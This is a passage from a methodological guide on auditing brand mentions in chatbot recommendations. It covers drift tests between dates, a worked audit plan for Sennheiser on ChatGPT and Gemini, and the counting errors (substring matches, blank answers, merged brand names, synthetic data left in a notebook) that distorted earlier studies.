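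Trends over time can also differ between systems. In the same data, brand visibility on ChatGPT fell by an average of 1.34% per round of data collection (95% interval 0.38% to 2.45%). Perplexity showed a smaller decline, and the other systems showed no clear trend. The evidence for Perplexity is weak because its interval barely excludes zero and the researchers tested several systems. An auditor who pooled all the systems would have reported a mild general decline.

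*System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) labels its results by system, because differences between services that search the web may come from how they find, rank or cite pages. Even a result reported for Perplexity alone therefore may not reflect only the language model it uses.

### Testing for drift between dates

If inclusion rates vary from day to day, the variance of the average rate also includes the between-day variance divided by the number of days. Adding runs or wordings on the same day doesn't reduce this term.

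Different lists on Monday and Tuesday are not by themselves evidence of drift. Schulte and colleagues found that brand sets from consecutive days overlapped by 45% to 59%, but repeats within one day can differ about as much. The auditor needs at least two runs on each date to check whether lists differ more between dates than within a single date.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used such a design for political judgements. Five model set-ups scored a list of items twice a day for 30 days. Every set-up's scores differed more between consecutive days than within a day. For presidential actions, the difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger. Some of this may be due to item order rather than drift, because the order changed each day but not between the two runs on one day. After 25 days, scores from four of the set-ups had moved by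 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the same-day differences of 0.67 to 0.88 points between those set-ups and other models.

For brands, the closest evidence is Żatuchin's forecasting study of Gemini, mostly without web search. In November, 178 of the 183 unanimous combinations were still unchanged. Extra runs added little in this study. After about 52 days, forecasts from twelve earlier answers had an average squared error of 0.0313, compared with 0.0328 for forecasts from six.

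Schulte and colleagues suggest that several weeks of daily data are necessary. In their data, the 95% margin for a brand's detection rate shrank from 10.5 points with 21 days to 6.5 points with 28. That is a 38% drop, but a third more independent days should narrow a margin by only about 13%. They calculated the margins from rolling windows, and long windows share most of their days, which probably makes the margins for those windows too small.

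The Dice Roll Method includes three tests for drift, each comparing an earlier group of runs with a later one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two groups. The Population Stability Index adds up the differences between the shares of results in each category, and a regression tests whether the average changed. On the gift questions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no drift in any of the 15 cells, but Żatuchin collected all those answers in 36 minutes.

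The other data sets showed that the regression badly underestimated the random error within a cell. On 180 control cells of politically neutral questions, it detected drift in 142, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected none. Żatuchin now recommends replacing the regression with a permutation test, using the stability index only with at least 20 runs in each period, and ignoring changes too small to matter.

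An auditor can easily adapt a permutation test to one brand. The auditor runs the same wordings on both dates and calculates the average change in the brand's inclusion rate. The auditor then shuffles the date labels among the runs of each wording thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a change at least as large as the real one. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles do, the auditor has evidence of drift.

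Using the same wordings on both dates makes the comparison more precise, because differences between wordings cancel out. In the example, with 20 wordings run five times on each date, the standard error of the change is 6.5 points. It would be 9.1 points if the second date used 20 new wordings.

### A worked audit plan

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often ChatGPT and Gemini name Sennheiser to people looking for travel headphones, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points for each chatbot. Before collecting any answers, the auditor asks a panel of customers to write their own questions and removes those that name a brand or set a budget.

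For the pilot, the auditor picks ten of the remaining wordings at random and runs each one ten times on each chatbot. In this invented example, ChatGPT names Sennheiser in 9, 9, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 of the ten runs, an average of 55%. The variance of the ten shares is 0.063, but part of it is noise between runs. To estimate the run variance, the auditor multiplies each share by one minus itself, averages the results and multiplies by 10/9, which gives 0.212. Each share comes from ten runs, so noise contributes a tenth of that, 0.021, to the variance between shares. Subtracting 0.021 from 0.063 leaves a between-wording variance of 0.042.

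**Runs and wordings.** Finding and checking another wording costs about as much as five runs, so the cheapest design uses

$$n = \sqrt{5 \times \frac{0.212}{0.042}} \approx 5$$

runs of each. A standard error of 5 points is a variance of 0.0025. The number of wordings required is therefore

$$m = \frac{0.042 + 0.212/5}{0.0025} \approx 34.$$

The ten pilot wordings were too few, because even with unlimited runs they would leave a variance of 0.0042, or a standard error of 6.5 points.

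Ten wordings give only a rough estimate of the between-wording variance, which could plausibly be from 0.01 to 0.19. The auditor therefore raises the number of wordings to 40, for an expected standard error of 4.6 points and a 95% margin of about 9 points. If the true variance is near the top of that range, the margin will be wider, and the auditor will be able to see this from the spread of the 40 shares.

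**Days and models.** The auditor runs all 40 wordings once a day for five days, instead of asking each question five times in a row. If only chance varies between days, Sennheiser's daily share should have a standard deviation of about 7 points. A much larger spread would suggest that the date matters and that the audit needs more days. The auditor calculates the number of wordings needed for Gemini from its own pilot results, which is also no more than 40 here, and reports Gemini's rate separately.

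| Stage | Wordings | Runs of each | Days | Runs per chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Main test | 40 | 5 | 5 | 200 |
| Repeat a month later | 40 | 5 | 5 | 200 |

The whole plan takes 1,000 runs for the two chatbots. At Żatuchin's estimate of half a cent per API call, that would cost about $5, though collecting answers from the consumer websites takes much more time. If the repeat uses the same 40 wordings and a change affects them all equally, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a rise or fall of about 13 points.

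If the pilot finds no mention of Sennheiser on either chatbot, the auditor can't use the pilot's variances to plan the main test. The best design is then to run as many wordings as possible once each. If Sennheiser doesn't appear in 59 randomly drawn wordings, the auditor can rule out an average inclusion rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, however much the rate differs between wordings. Running 40 wordings five times each would take 200 runs and guarantee only an upper bound of 7.2%, because the chatbot might always name Sennheiser under a few wordings that the auditor didn't draw. Those 200 runs would support a bound of 1.5% only if wording made no difference to the brand's chances.

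## Which counting mistakes can look like instability or omission?

All the calculations so far assume that the counts are right. But a chatbot returns text, and a person or program has to turn that text into a table of brands before anyone can calculate an inclusion rate. Take this invented answer to a question about travel headphones:

> The Sony WH-1000XM6 beats everything else on a long flight. Bose's QuietComfort Ultra is more comfortable, and Sennheiser's Momentum 4 lasts longer on a charge. I'd skip the AirPods Max, which are heavy.

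A careful reader would record Sony, Bose and Sennheiser as the three recommendations. A program that searches for brand names and ignores capitalization would also count the verb "beats" as the brand Beats. If its list of names includes "AirPods", it would add Apple too, even though the answer advises against AirPods.

Suppose the next answer recommends the same three headphones but calls Sony's "the best" and leaves out the AirPods. Without "AirPods" on its list, the program would find four brands in the first answer and three in the second, giving a Jaccard similarity of 0.75 even though the recommendations are identical.

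Other mistakes make lists look steadier than they are, and some hide or invent an omission.

| Counting mistake | Effect on measured stability | Effect on omission |
|---|---|---|
| Counting one brand under several names | Too low | Invents one if nobody searches for the name the chatbot uses |
| Merging several brands under one parent | Too high | Hides one |
| Finding a name inside ordinary words | Too high if the word is in nearly every answer, too low if it comes and goes | Hides one |
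| Counting every mention as a recommendation | Too high if the question itself names the brand; otherwise either way | Hides one |
| Scoring blank answers as naming no brands | Too low if only some runs are blank | Can invent one |
| Cutting answers off before they end | Usually too low | Can invent one for brands late in the list |
| Allowing only a few brands per answer | Often too high | Can make a low rank look like an omission |

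### Names inside longer words

The best-documented case is *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, the study of fifty brands. Its first version counted a brand whenever the letters of its name appeared in an answer, even inside other words. It therefore counted "they", "key" and "journey" as mentions of the consulting firm EY, and found the firm in 2,912 of 3,750 answers. The corrected count was 437. EY's share of consulting answers fell from 95.5% to 58.8%, and the firm dropped from first place to sixth out of ten.

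The first program recorded 14,005 appearances across all fifty brands. Requiring each name to stand as a separate word removed 3,370 of them, and finer rules about capitals and context removed only 172 more.

The same mistake hid a near-total omission. The program counted Implement Consulting as appearing in 735 answers, mostly because "implement" and "implementation" are common words in business advice. Only 13 of those appearances remained after the correction, which lowered the firm's inclusion rate from about 20% (95% interval roughly 18% to 21%) to 0.3%.

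More runs can't fix this kind of error. Let $r$ be a brand's true inclusion rate, $s$ the share of its real appearances that the program finds, and $f$ the share of other answers in which the program finds it by mistake. The recorded rate will then average

$$r_{\text{recorded}} = s\,r + f(1-r).$$

More runs don't correct this error, because the formula doesn't include the number of runs. For Implement Consulting, $f$ was about 19%, so a larger audit would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong figure. The recorded rate can also be too low. If the program doesn't recognize the name the chatbot uses for a brand, $s$ is 0 and the recorded rate is 0. After 59 runs, the auditor would confidently rule out a rate of 5%, even though the brand might be in every answer.

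False matches also made the chatbots seem to disagree more than they did. All three systems had the same most-named brand for 41.6% of questions in the first version and 57.2% after the corrections. In the first version, EY was often the most-named brand in answers about other industries. When effects are averaged over the possible orders of the corrections, the new matching rules account for about 9 percentage points of the rise. Counting only brands from the question's own industry, which removes many of the same errors, accounts for about 10. Other rule changes lowered the figure by about 3 points.

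Of 157 quantities in the tables of the study's first version, 132 didn't change, 12 flipped and 13 changed in some other way. The leading brands in the other four industries stayed the same. The counting mistakes most affected brands whose names are very short or are ordinary words.

### One set of answers, two counts

Żatuchin found a more extreme case when correcting the Dice Roll Method. A program had counted brands in answers about Valentine's gifts using a dictionary of more than 140 consumer brands, again without requiring matches to be separate words. It found 117 matches in 100 answers from GPT and Grok. The strings "away" and "ember" made up 100 of those matches, and 89 of the 117 were inside longer words, as "ember" would be in "remember". When language models later extracted the brands from the same answers, they found only about a dozen.

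For Gemini, which did name many brands, the two methods gave different counts for the same answers. The dictionary count averaged 11.3 brands when the gift was for a man and 12.9 when it was for a woman. The later extraction averaged 7.9 and 8.2, which reduced the gap between the groups from 1.6 brands to 0.3, though even the larger gap could easily have been chance.

Gemini also looked less consistent by the second method. The variance in brand count between repeats of a question was 0.94 times the average count with the dictionary and 2.37 times with the later extraction. That implies a typical spread of about 3 brands around an average of 12 with the dictionary, and about 4 around an average of 8 with the extraction. Nobody had checked either method against answers labelled by people, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

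### Spelling variants, product lines and parent brands

The opposite mistake is to count one brand as several. If "Arc'teryx" and "Arcteryx" are separate entries, two identical recommendations look different, and each spelling has a lower inclusion rate than the brand as a whole.

Malthouse and colleagues dealt with this by making a dictionary of names for each product category, including spelling and formatting variants, abbreviations, parent brands and product lines. They kept the original answers, extracted the names in order and retained the first five different brands. If two names in one answer belonged to the same brand, they kept only the higher position. SparkToro's team also merged names after collecting the answers.

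Malthouse and colleagues asked for brand names alone in a fixed format, so their program didn't have to search through prose, where it could mistake "they" for EY. But when names are merged after a five-name limit, an answer that lists a company and one of its product lines ends up with only four brands. The company has taken an extra place that a competitor might have filled, and the inclusion rates don't show this.

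How far to merge brand names depends on the question. Stanley Black & Decker owns DeWalt, Craftsman and Black+Decker. An auditor who counted parent companies would find Stanley Black & Decker in all the drill lists, because each one includes DeWalt, and would not notice that Craftsman and Black+Decker were missing. Merging by parent suits an investor in the company, but not someone who wants to know whether shoppers hear about cheaper drills.

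A parent company's name can also cover very different businesses. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* tracked Amazon as a retailer, so its program doesn't count "AWS", Amazon's cloud service, unless the answer also contains the word "Amazon". The language models that checked the program did count AWS as Amazon, so they marked four such cases as misses by the program. Neither rule is wrong in general, but Amazon's inclusion rate depends on which one the auditor uses.

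### Brands mentioned but not recommended

An answer can name a brand to warn against it, compare it with something better or say that another product works with it. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* counts all of these because it defines inclusion as any mention, favourable or not.

When a question names brands, their repetition in the answers can look like a stable preference. A chatbot asked to compare Stripe with Adyen, for example, will almost certainly mention both. The first version described all 250 questions as free of brand names, but 55 named at least one tracked brand. Most of the 55 were in a block of 50 comparison questions, where the most-named brand appeared in practically every answer. Leaving out that block lowers the share of questions with a brand in at least 80% of answers from 81.6% to 77.0%.

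Mentions are harder to classify when the question names no brand. The program found Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, in 3 of 13 answers about AI software for radiology. A language model that read the same answers found each tracked brand in at most two. Some of the answers may have mentioned Epic only as a system the radiology software has to connect to. An auditor needs a written rule for what counts as a recommendation and a person to apply it in such cases.

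### Blank and unfinished answers

In that study, 136 of the 1,250 answers GPT-5.2 returned in February 2026 were blank, including 83 to comparison questions. The first version counted these blanks as answers that named no brands. The corrected version treats them as missing and also reports the results with them counted the original way.

Counting blank answers as zeros lowers every brand's inclusion rate at once. Suppose a brand appears in all ten answers from Gemini and Perplexity combined, and all five from GPT-5.2 are blank. Its inclusion rate is 100% if the blanks are treated as missing data and 67% if they count as zeros.

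| Result | Blanks missing | Blanks counted as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a brand in at least 80% of answers | 204 | 190 |
| Questions with no tracked brand in half the answers | 19 | 21 |
| Jaccard similarity between GPT-5.2's runs | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Run variance in the number of brands | 0.080 | 0.111 |

Counting blank answers as zeros is reasonable for measuring what users receive, since a shopper who gets a blank answer sees no brands, but it is misleading for measuring which brands a model prefers. The blanks fell mainly on one kind of question, so if they are treated as missing, the remaining answers may not represent GPT-5.2 well. When the study repeated the questions in September, no answer was blank. That suggests a technical fault, but the February records don't include the reason each answer ended, so nobody can establish the cause.

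The first version, which grouped answers by topic, put the 136 blank answers in three clusters of their own. It reported these clusters, which matched none of the questions, as if the chatbots had created new product categories.

The first version of the study also entered zeros for rates that could not be calculated. To see whether brand B crowds out brand A, the study compares how often A appears in answers with and without B. If B never appears, A has no rate in answers with B, but the first version set that rate to zero. This made A seem to appear only when B was absent. Even with the corrected matches, these zeros made crowding-out seem about 1.5 times as common as its opposite. When those comparisons are excluded, it is only about a quarter as common.

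Unfinished answers are harder to spot than blank ones. The study limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, and 126 of GPT-5.2's September answers reached it, so some probably stopped partway through a list. Agreement between the three systems rose by 3.6 percentage points from February to September with these answers included, and by 1.2 points without them. Both increases are small enough that they could be due to chance.

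### How synthetic data set the number of runs

The first version of the Dice Roll Method recommended 5 to 7 runs for exploratory work, 10 to 12 to confirm a finding and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. It based these recommendations on generalizability coefficients of 0.58 at 5 runs, 0.74 at 10 and 0.81 at 15, calculated from a variance of 0.202 between cells and a run variance of 0.724.

Żatuchin explains in the correction that the analysis notebook loaded the real chatbot answers, but a later step replaced them with synthetic data, so both variances came from the synthetic data. Programmers often test code on such data, so the step may have been left over from testing. The formula was correct, and with those variances it gives about 15 runs for a coefficient of 0.80. With the real data, the number of runs depended on which questions were compared, so Żatuchin withdrew the fixed recommendations.

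The synthetic results would have been hard to recognise from their shape, because the coefficient rises smoothly with the number of runs whatever variances go into the formula. Żatuchin found a similar problem in another analysis, of how quickly averages became more precise. The standard error fell by 55.3% between two runs and ten, but the resampling method produces that figure for any data. The number of rows was a better clue, because the first version reported 450 observations in 75 cells, whereas the real gift data contain 150 answers in 15 cells.

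The test for drift in the gift answers had a separate mistake. It did use the real files, but it took the number of brands from a column that counted the word "Research".

### Checks before and after counting

An auditor should decide which names count for each brand before seeing any results, because an auditor who decides afterwards could pick whichever figure suits the argument. The corrected version of *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* uses 77 names for its 50 brands. Twenty-two are also ordinary words and count only when capitalized, and eight need a suitable context, so "Block" counts in an answer about payments but "H&R Block" doesn't. The study applied the same rules in February and September. Even a reasonable choice of names can change a result. Twelve of the 27 appearances credited to Bolt Market were of the name "Bolt Food", and excluding them would lower the brand's share from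 3.6% to 2.0%.

The next step is for people to label a random sample without seeing the program's results. They need to check some of its matches for false ones and read some whole answers for brands it missed. The study drew 300 matches and 100 whole answers. Two language models judged all 300 matches correct and found that the program had caught 278 of 282 brand appearances. These are good results, but a planned check of 78 items by hand was not yet complete, and two language models can make the same mistakes. The program also failed on 14 of 20 sentences written to cause errors, which shows where it is weak but not how often it fails on ordinary answers.

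A general sample reveals little about a brand that the program never finds, so the auditor should search all the saved answers for looser versions of the brand's name, including product names and misspellings, and read every hit. The auditor can also read 59 randomly chosen answers in full. If the brand appears in none of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than 5% of the saved answers.

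Comparing the results of two extraction methods takes less work than labelling by hand. When the results differ, as they did for Gemini's gifts, at least one method is wrong. But the comparison misses any error that both methods make, which is more likely if they use the same list of names. A program that matches names and a language model that reads the whole answer are less likely to make the same mistake.

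Some errors are visible from the rates alone, because an inclusion rate cannot exceed 1. In a file released with the first version of the study, 800 of the 2,500 rates were above 1, some as high as 3.0. The calculation had divided appearances in the answers of all three systems by the five runs of one system.

Publishing the raw answers lets others repeat the count. Żatuchin could correct EY's total because the original text still existed, and both sets of answers from that study are now public. The gift study is harder to check because the brand dictionary is lost and the answers from its longest series (40 runs per question) are not in the public files. An auditor should therefore save the list of names and the counting code along with the answers, and record the model version and the reason each answer ended.
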